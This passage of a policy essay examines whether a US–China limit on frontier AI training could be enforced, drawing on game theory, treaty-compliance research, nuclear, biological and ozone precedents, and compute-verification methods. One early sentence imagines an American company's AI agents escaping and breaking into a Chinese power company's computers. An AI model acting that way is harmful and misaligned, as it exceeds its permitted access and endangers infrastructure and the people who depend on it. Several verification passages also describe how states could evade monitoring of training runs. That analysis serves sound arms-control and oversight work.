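Some analysts think the incident channel is valuable even though it is modest. ABC News reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw an attempt to make stability more "durable and institutionalized" and less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. Bessent's refusal to let competition affect the military principle suggests a similar approach, in which the governments start with matters that don't require either to give up its position in the race.

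The case for such a channel is strongest for accidents. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack and respond in kind. A quick call explaining the accident could prevent that, provided they believed it. Neither side wants a war, so both have a reason to use the channel even if nobody can punish them for staying silent, which makes this a small self-enforcing agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August.

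The two countries had been negotiating the test ban for years, though, so the hotline did not cause it. A channel for reporting accidents also does not remove the advantage of racing, and officials who can point to one may feel less pressure to attempt anything harder. It would help with a later agreement mainly by building a record of how openly each government reports incidents. Prompt reporting of an embarrassing incident would give the other government some reason to believe the next statement, but if both kept quiet until journalists found out, they would have less reason to trust each other.

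The Center on International Cooperation describes coordination as happening at three levels: groups of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new processes open to all countries, where the other two might eventually meet. These efforts could complement each other. States that signed in Paris could develop common tests, the UN panel could publish the evidence, and the United States and China could adopt whatever proved useful without accepting a regulator above them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on what counts as an incident and how many hours each side has to report one, without either country giving up any of its lead.

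## Do agreements between states hold without a government above them?

If Trump and Xi agreed in Miami to limit the training of frontier models, neither could take the other to court for breaking the deal. Premise 4 implies that such a deal would not last. The idea goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, as England's civil wars were ending.

### What Hobbes thought about states

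Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword "are but words". When one side of a bargain has to act first, the other can take the benefit and give nothing back, so Hobbes says that whoever goes first "does but betray himself to his enemy". If nobody has power over both sides, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. A government makes it safe to go first by punishing people who don't do their part.

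Hobbes applied only some of this to states. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, and listed their forts, guns and spies, but he did not conclude that kings needed a ruler above them. He thought that a king who guards his borders also protects his subjects' work, so hostility between states does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government. In a later chapter, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, he calls leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Such a league holds until one side has good reason to distrust the other.

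Armitage (2006), in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, finds that Hobbes wrote little about relations between states, and that scholars only recently made him the great theorist of international anarchy. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* notes that a strict parallel between people and states would have required a world state, which Hobbes never recommended. He also thought that once one party had kept its side of a bargain, the other had a duty to do the same. Premise 4 therefore goes further than Hobbes did.

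Hobbes's reason for exempting states may not apply to AI. He assumed that people could farm and trade in reasonable safety while their ruler stood armed at the border. If a race to superintelligence could kill everyone, a strong border would not protect them. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued in 1969 that states with nuclear weapons are much more like Hobbes's individuals, because they can destroy each other completely. Someone who accepts Hobbes's reasoning could therefore want a world government today even though Hobbes did not, unless states have some other way to make each other keep agreements.

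### Playing the game more than once

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state chose once. Real governments deal with each other for decades, and each can respond this year to what the other did last year. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for computer programs to play the dilemma against each other many times, with the same payoffs as in the earlier table. The simplest program, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever its opponent had just done. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

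Axelrod's best-known historical example comes from the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shelling each other's supply roads or shooting at mealtimes. No one enforced these truces, and commanders on both sides wanted their soldiers to fight. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids that the soldiers could not fake.

The mathematics shows when this kind of restraint can last. Let T be a state's payoff for racing alone, R its payoff for joint restraint and P its payoff for joint racing. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth

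R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + wP / (1 − w).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R / (1 − w) is no smaller than the second amount. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 2/4, so each state must care about the next round at least half as much as about this one. If the payoff from racing alone rises to 50, the right side becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. A state that gives the next round a weight of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5% per round, would keep the agreement only if the payoff from racing alone were 41 or less.

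Milder punishments work only if states are more patient. Against tit for tat, a state could race for one round, get 0 in one round of retaliation, and then return to the agreement. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight has to be at least two thirds to remove the gain from doing this.

A "round" is the time one state needs to notice a breach and respond. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.95 gives the next three months a weight of about 0.99. If racing alone is worth 50, an agreement between two such governments would fail if each needed a year to notice and respond to a breach, but could hold if each needed three months. The weight also depends on how likely each side thinks the agreement is to end for other reasons. A 10% chance each year that a new leader will abandon it lowers a weight of 0.95 to about 0.86.

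When the condition is met, restraint can last once it begins. But if both states already race in every round, neither gains by stopping alone, however patient it is. They need some way to move from racing to restraint, which is why expectations and trust matter so much.

### When nobody can punish the winner

The calculation assumes that a cheater ends up with P, the payoff for joint racing, because the other state starts racing too. Suppose instead that racing alone gives a state a lead that nobody can undo, and that it gets W in every later round. W then replaces P in the condition:

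w ≥ (T − R) / (T − W).

If W equals R, the right side is 1, and the condition cannot be met because no state values the future quite as much as the present. If W is larger than R, cheating leaves a state better off in every round, so patience does not help. A permanent advantage would especially tempt a state that thinks about the long term.

Even a chance of such a win can break the agreement. Suppose a breach has probability q of winning the race for good, which is worth 5 in every later round, and otherwise leads to joint racing, which is worth 1. Each later round is then worth 1 + 4q on average. If q is one quarter, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If q is one half, no weight below 1 is enough. Premise 4 is most convincing here, because many people who want to build superintelligence, or to ban it, expect it to give its owner this kind of advantage.

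The agreement could still hold for two reasons. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so if the other side notices in time, it can respond before the lead becomes permanent, which makes q smaller. And if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the danger to the winner, T and W are lower than they look, but this deters a state only if it believes it before cheating.

### Adding an outside penalty

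The penalty in the earlier one-round example was certain to follow a breach. Suppose instead that someone detects a breach with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. A state whose rival keeps the agreement gets R by keeping it too, and on average T − pF by breaking it, so it complies if

p × F ≥ T − R.

The penalty has to grow as the chance of detection falls. With R at 3, it must be at least this large:

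| Chance of detection | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 2.2 | 52 |
| **50%** | 4 | 94 |
| **10%** | 20 | 470 |

When the temptation to break the agreement is small, even poor detection is enough, because a penalty of 20 is plausible if joint restraint is worth 3 a round. A large enough penalty becomes hard to find when the temptation is large, so raising the chance of detection matters more than finding harsher punishments.

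Retaliation by the other party is also a penalty. A state that triggers permanent racing loses R − P in every later round, which is worth

w(R − P) / (1 − w)

to it today. With a weight of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, that comes to 18. If racing alone pays 50, the temptation is 47, so an outside enforcer would have to add only 29, provided that somebody is certain to notice the breach. The enforcer therefore does not have to be strong enough to hold the agreement together alone. But neither kind of penalty works on a winner who has become too powerful to punish.

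Anyone with enough power can enforce an agreement, and some of the scholars who care most about enforcement do not expect a world government to do it.

### Do states comply because treaties ask so little?

In the 1970s, many political scientists thought that open trade and stable currencies depended on a dominant power, first Britain and then the United States. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that much cooperation continued as American dominance declined because international institutions help states cooperate, even without the power to force them. These institutions show governments what others are doing and make new agreements easier to negotiate. They also connect different issues, so a state that cheats on one can lose out on others.

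*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, a later article by Axelrod and Keohane, names three main influences on whether states cooperate: how far their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them and how many of them are involved. It adds that leaders' perceptions are often decisive. For the United States and China, the last two influences are fairly favorable, since only two states are involved and they will be dealing with each other for a long time. How far their interests overlap on AI is less clear, and Trump and Xi describe the danger very differently.

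The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that punishment has little to do with why states keep treaties. They thought governments mostly comply, and that the usual causes of breaches are unclear text, a lack of money or skilled officials, or a change in circumstances. They wanted states to treat a breach as a problem to solve together, with better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They thought openness could deter even deliberate cheating, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less. They also distrusted sanctions, which mainly let strong states punish weak ones.

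American companies and California may already count training operations slightly differently, so a US–China limit on training compute would lead to honest disputes about what counts. A committee that could settle these disputes quickly would keep some of them from being mistaken for cheating.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but think this shows much less than it seems to. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras, which now rehearse less, make no more mistakes in concert than those in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras that rehearse less may simply play easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break.

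Downs and colleagues argue that the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on payoffs they chose for the example, but cooperation also becomes harder to sustain in the formula above when T rises.

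Their history of arms control partly supports them. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Both were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones it knew of.

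Later treaties fit the theory less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the START treaty of 1991 cut nuclear warheads by about 40%, although neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues suspect that these cuts were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system was about to collapse. That explains START better than the 1987 treaty, since hardly anyone expected the collapse in 1987. The earlier treaty lasted three decades, even though the only penalty for breaking it was that the other side could break it too. The United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

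Trade better supports the argument of Downs and colleagues. The old trade agreement, GATT, used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The United States later weakened this system by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019, a government that loses a case has been able to stall by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

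A limit on frontier training would be a deep agreement, because each side would give up something it's spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get. So the record of compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that such a limit would hold. Downs and colleagues agree with premise 4 that deep agreements need punishment, but not that one body has to be stronger than everyone else. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, with states punishing breaches themselves.

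### Why the number of countries matters

The economist Scott Barrett worked out in 1994 which environmental treaties could enforce themselves. In a simple version of the problem, 100 countries can each cut pollution. A country that makes a cut pays c, and each of the 100 countries gains 1. Members of a treaty keep cutting only while it has at least c members, because with fewer, each member pays more than it gains.

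If c is 2.5, the treaty will have three members. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting pollution. A fourth country would rather stay out, since it gets 3 from the members' cuts and would net only 1.5 if it joined and cut too. The three members gain 0.5 each, although every country would gain 97.5 if they all cut. If c is 94.5, the treaty will have 95 members, but even full cooperation would be worth only 5.5 to each country. Barrett concludes that large treaties can be self-enforcing mainly when countries have little to gain from them.

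The result is more encouraging if only two countries matter. If each gains from restraint only when both practise it, and the agreement ends when either leaves, neither has a reason to leave. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore be both deep and self-enforcing, as long as each could see what the other was doing and respond in time. Premise 4 would get stronger as more countries became able to build frontier models, since each could hope that the others would hold back even if it didn't.

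### A review of 224 studies

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The researchers put the results on a common scale to compare, for example, a change in pollution with a change in child labour.

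Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expelling a member) was the only one of the four design features they compared that was linked to better results. The other three were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency.

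The finding is good evidence for Downs and colleagues, and a problem for Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. It is also unlikely to have come from trying many comparisons, because the published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a plan to compare treaties by how strongly states enforced them.

But governments decide which treaties get penalties. If they mainly add penalties to treaties they already intend to keep, the penalties may be a sign of commitment more than a cause of success. It is also hard to measure the effect of a treaty that almost every country has joined, such as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, because there are so few non-members to compare with. And some treaties could have worked well even if treaties had "no measurable effect" on average.

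The review also defined enforcement narrowly, as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific penalty, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier. It therefore did not test the enforcement that repeated games rely on, where one party responds directly to the other. It also left out treaties between two countries, which include most US–Soviet arms agreements.

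Trade treaties succeeded whether or not they had formal penalties. One likely reason is that members can retaliate themselves, by raising a tariff within weeks and lowering it afterwards. Poirier also says that treaties negotiated by few countries, perhaps fewer than five, seemed to do better. Both findings suggest that a deal between two powers could work without a world court if each could quickly withhold something from the other.

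### Four attempts to control dangerous technology

Governments have tried several combinations of checking and punishment.

| Agreement | Who checked? | Who punished? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan (1946)** | A UN authority that would also have run the dangerous facilities | The UN, with no veto to protect violators | States never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
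| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The Security Council and individual states | Most members complied, North Korea built a bomb, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Nobody | Nobody in practice | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme |
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | Member states' own reports, and scientists who measured the air | Other members, by restricting trade | Production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals almost ended |

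*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) uses similar cases to argue that a treaty against superintelligence would have precedents. Scher, who helped draft such a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't claim that these cases make it look easy.

**The Baruch Plan** came closest to what premise 4 requires. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Punishment for violations would be guaranteed, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December, a UN commission approved the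 plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because it included a strong enforcer, which is evidence against premise 4, the claim that agreements fail because they lack one. Moscow expected the United States and its friends to control the authority, and did not want inspectors all over Soviet territory. Inspectors in AI laboratories would meet similar resistance. Chatham House, the London think tank, also argues that the United States has no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it could do so at home.

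In one respect, a deal on AI is easier than a deal on nuclear weapons was in 1946. A freeze then would have left the United States with the bomb and the Soviet Union without it, whereas China already has strong models of its own and could accept a freeze without giving up everything. A deal on AI is harder in other respects, because private companies build AI while governments own nuclear weapons, and a finished model is harder to guard than uranium.

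**The Non-Proliferation Treaty** leaves enforcement to states, and its record is mixed. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. All other members agree not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, three of which never joined the treaty. The treaty's defenders give it much of the credit for keeping the number low, although American security guarantees probably also persuaded countries such as Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons.

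North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, so the checking worked. But any attack risked a war that would devastate Seoul, and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which have hurt the country badly but have not made it disarm. North Korea is a real case of a cheater that became too dangerous to punish, as in the calculation with W.

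States acted against Iran before it had a bomb. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium was. Force can therefore delay a nuclear programme but also make it harder to check. Israel and the United States did not need a world government to use force, but they were far stronger than Iran. No state could attack the United States or China in the same way without risking nuclear war.

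The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear power stations use uranium far less enriched than a bomb needs, so states can share nuclear power without sharing weapons. Scher points out that more powerful AI systems are also more dangerous. The treaty has survived North Korea's bomb because other countries can deter its use, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single failure.

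**The Biological Weapons Convention** shows that a state can break an agreement when nobody checks compliance. The convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, yet around the time it signed, it was creating Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that worked on weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

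In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the cause only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described the programme. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, said he had believed the United States was cheating too. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to show him that they weren't.

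This is evidence against the view that states mostly break treaties by accident. But it is weak evidence about whether inspections would have worked without a world government, because nobody tried them. The United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001, partly because it thought they would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), states would still find it hard to agree on new duties, even a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

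A frontier training run would be easier for an enforcer to detect than a secret germ laboratory, because the run needs a huge data centre with the power supply of a town. Smaller AI projects would be harder to detect, as a laboratory is. Governments' motives also differ. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because its leaders thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, whereas no leading government thinks AI would add so little.

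**The Montreal Protocol** is the most successful of the four, and its penalties cost the least to impose. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Members agreed to cut production in stages. They also agreed to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose much of its market. Poorer countries got extra time, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. Every country in the UN has now joined.

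Downs and colleagues used the protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They cited Barrett's early view that it might have achieved little more than countries would have done anyway, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. Barrett later gave its trade measures much more credit, arguing that once enough countries had joined, each remaining country was better off inside than outside, so members rarely had to impose the threatened trade restrictions. Both views could be right about different periods, because the first cuts were modest but members later agreed to eliminate the chemicals almost completely.

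The protocol's later troubles support both sides of the argument about punishment. Russia missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Other members limited its CFC exports and paid to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering a factory. The Chinese government itself cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

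A country might respond to the threat of losing AI chips much as others did to the threat of losing trade in CFCs. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence. Far more money is also at stake in AI. Scher puts the market for CFCs at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value in 2025 at $4 trillion. Comparing sales with a company's value overstates the gap, but it is still enormous. Time matters even more. The ozone layer can recover after several years of illegal emissions, so Montreal's members could find the breach late and correct it slowly.

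## Could breaches of an AI agreement be detected?

Members of the Montreal Protocol had years to find illegal CFC production, but a breach of an AI agreement could cause harm within weeks or months. The chance of detecting it in time depends mainly on how much hardware it needs. Inspectors would probably find a secret project with a hundred thousand chips but miss one with a hundred.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

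Unlike algorithms and data, AI chips are objects that inspectors can count, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore record new chips at a few factories and follow them to registered data centres. If inspectors kept losing track of chips, governments could halt production until the problem was fixed. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. But China is openly building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access there too.

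Large data centres are also hard to hide. Researchers usually measure their size in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and a site that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one.

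### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared data centres also do anything undeclared? Are there data centres that nobody declared? Anyone cheating needs to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

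They propose six largely independent layers of checks, all designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it observes | What it would catch | How it could fail | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip's own signed record of what it ran | False or incomplete declarations | The owner or manufacturer defeats the chip's security | Partly, but probably not secure enough against a state |
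| **Network taps** | Data moving between chips | Undeclared work at a known site | The taps see too little of the traffic, or cannot decrypt it | Designs only |
| **Physical sensors** | Power use, heat and similar signals | More computing than the owner declared | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Sensors exist, but the methods for interpreting them are unfinished |
| **Whistleblowers** | What employees know | Breaches that involve many people | The team is small and loyal, or afraid | Yes |
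| **Interviews** | Employees' answers to inspectors | Cover stories that do not match | Employees lie convincingly | Yes |
| **National intelligence** | Communications, purchases and informants | Secret projects and hidden sites | The other state is good at keeping secrets | Yes |

The chip-based layer would reveal the most. The chip would start only with approved system software and hold a secret key that its owner could not read. It could use this key to sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Nvidia and others already sell chips with some of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt the features would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security technologies. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about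 $120 billion.

Physical sensors avoid this problem because they are separate from the chips. Inspectors would also do spot checks, repeating random segments of a declared training run on computers they trust to see whether the results match. The spot checks would show that the declared work is genuine. Inspectors would then use the sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total and look for any that the owner had not declared.

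The lower the cap on the size of a training run, the harder it is for inspectors to detect a breach. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40% of an H100's top speed. Together they perform about 10^26 operations a month. If the inspectors' estimate of that total is off by 5% (a figure chosen only for illustration), they could miss about 5 × 10^24 operations a month. The owner would need more than a year and a half to hide a run of 10^26 operations within that margin, but only about six days to hide one of 10^24.

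Detection methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for an early version of Gemini, so a large secret project would have many potential informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose a small team and watch it closely, and the team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

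Several weak layers of detection can together be a strong deterrent. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a breach, and they worked independently, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. A much smaller penalty would then deter a breach. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

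### What governments could use now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that most of the technical methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. They argue that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres almost immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

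Inspectors could also restrict the cables that connect chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that run a finished text model need to send out little more than text. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a model for users but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

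Some of the missing technology is in development because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location from a distance. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported chips.

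The network of servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for this industry. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect a theft during shipping. A skilled adversary might also be able to interfere with the timing. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a simpler check, in which an official picks a chip at random and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly, so this would not disrupt them much.

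In-person inspections can also fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived an inspection meant to confirm where restricted servers were. The IAEA made a more serious mistake in Iraq in the 1980s, when it concentrated on checking particular facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It now considers all the information it has about a country's nuclear activities. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they visited only the data centres on an official list.

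### Inspecting without learning secrets

An inspector with full access to a data centre could steal a model's weights, which would give a rival most of what the developer had spent billions to create, or the training code, which would help the rival build the next model. Disclosing a data centre's location reveals much less. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so a register of data centres should be easier to negotiate than access to what the chips are doing.

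One solution is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies the computers and protects them from tampering, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls what leaves the building. The developer's code and model go in, and only a short answer comes out, such as whether a training run stayed below the cap. Nobody has yet built such a centre to check an agreement between rival states. However, the UK AI Security Institute has used security features in chips to test AI confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

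*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would record all the traffic as hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. Anyone with the original data can check that it matches its hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the developer would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure centre for checking.

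They would not have to check everything. If a developer has misreported a fraction p of its records, then k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

Neither side would trust a chip the other had made, but the design doesn't need a processor that both trust, because a simple optical splitter lets the developer see exactly what the device sends to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody carried results out of the building. It's also hard to repeat an AI computation exactly, because the same model can give slightly different results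 each time, and a cheat might hide information in those differences. The device can monitor only data centres that inspectors know about.

Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Governments would want to keep foreign inspectors and their equipment out, and an agreement could allow less intrusive checks there. But each side would then suspect the other of moving its forbidden work to those sites. One compromise would let intelligence agencies keep large computers but limit the number of AI chips in them.

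### Hidden sites and untraced chips

Governments would be starting late, because companies have already installed millions of chips without inspectors watching. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

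*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that these older chips can't be ignored, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. It also predicts that voluntary declarations would fail, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

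How many hidden chips are too many depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the same useful speed as before, hidden sites would reach these limits after the following times:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | How visible is the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 9.5 months | 790 years | Looks like ordinary commercial equipment |
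| **1,000** | 29 days | 79 years | Hard to tell from a hotel or hospital |
| **10,000** | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide it |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

A cap of 10^27 training operations would be fairly easy to police, because a violator would need a huge site for most of a year. But it would allow models trained with ten times California's legal threshold, and nobody knows whether those would be safe. A cap of 10^24 leaves a much larger margin of safety, but a violator could break it in a month with a thousand hidden chips, which satellites would probably not find.

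The estimate that detection gets much harder below 10,000 chips comes largely from Clymer's test, which used public satellite images. Intelligence agencies have better images, as well as informants and intercepted messages, so they may be able to find smaller sites. But Clymer's sample did not consist of sites that a government was actively hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

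### How a fixed limit decays

Better techniques will weaken even a cap that inspectors can police today, as they did California's threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Groups of 16 H100s or fewer, which cost up to about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside monitored sites. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would reach the cap in

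10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. With faster, less precise arithmetic they might take two. They would pass the 10^22 mark, where they need approval, after only 18 days, but no inspector would be there to notice.

Five years is probably long enough to discourage most people. But suppose algorithms improve so that each year developers can reach the same capability with a fraction of the computing. The paper uses an older estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold. The time that 16 chips need to match what 10^24 operations could do at the start then shrinks quickly:

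| Years after the agreement starts | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 years | 5 years |
| **1** | 20 months | 10 months |
| **2** | 200 days | 50 days |
| **3** | 67 days | 8 days |

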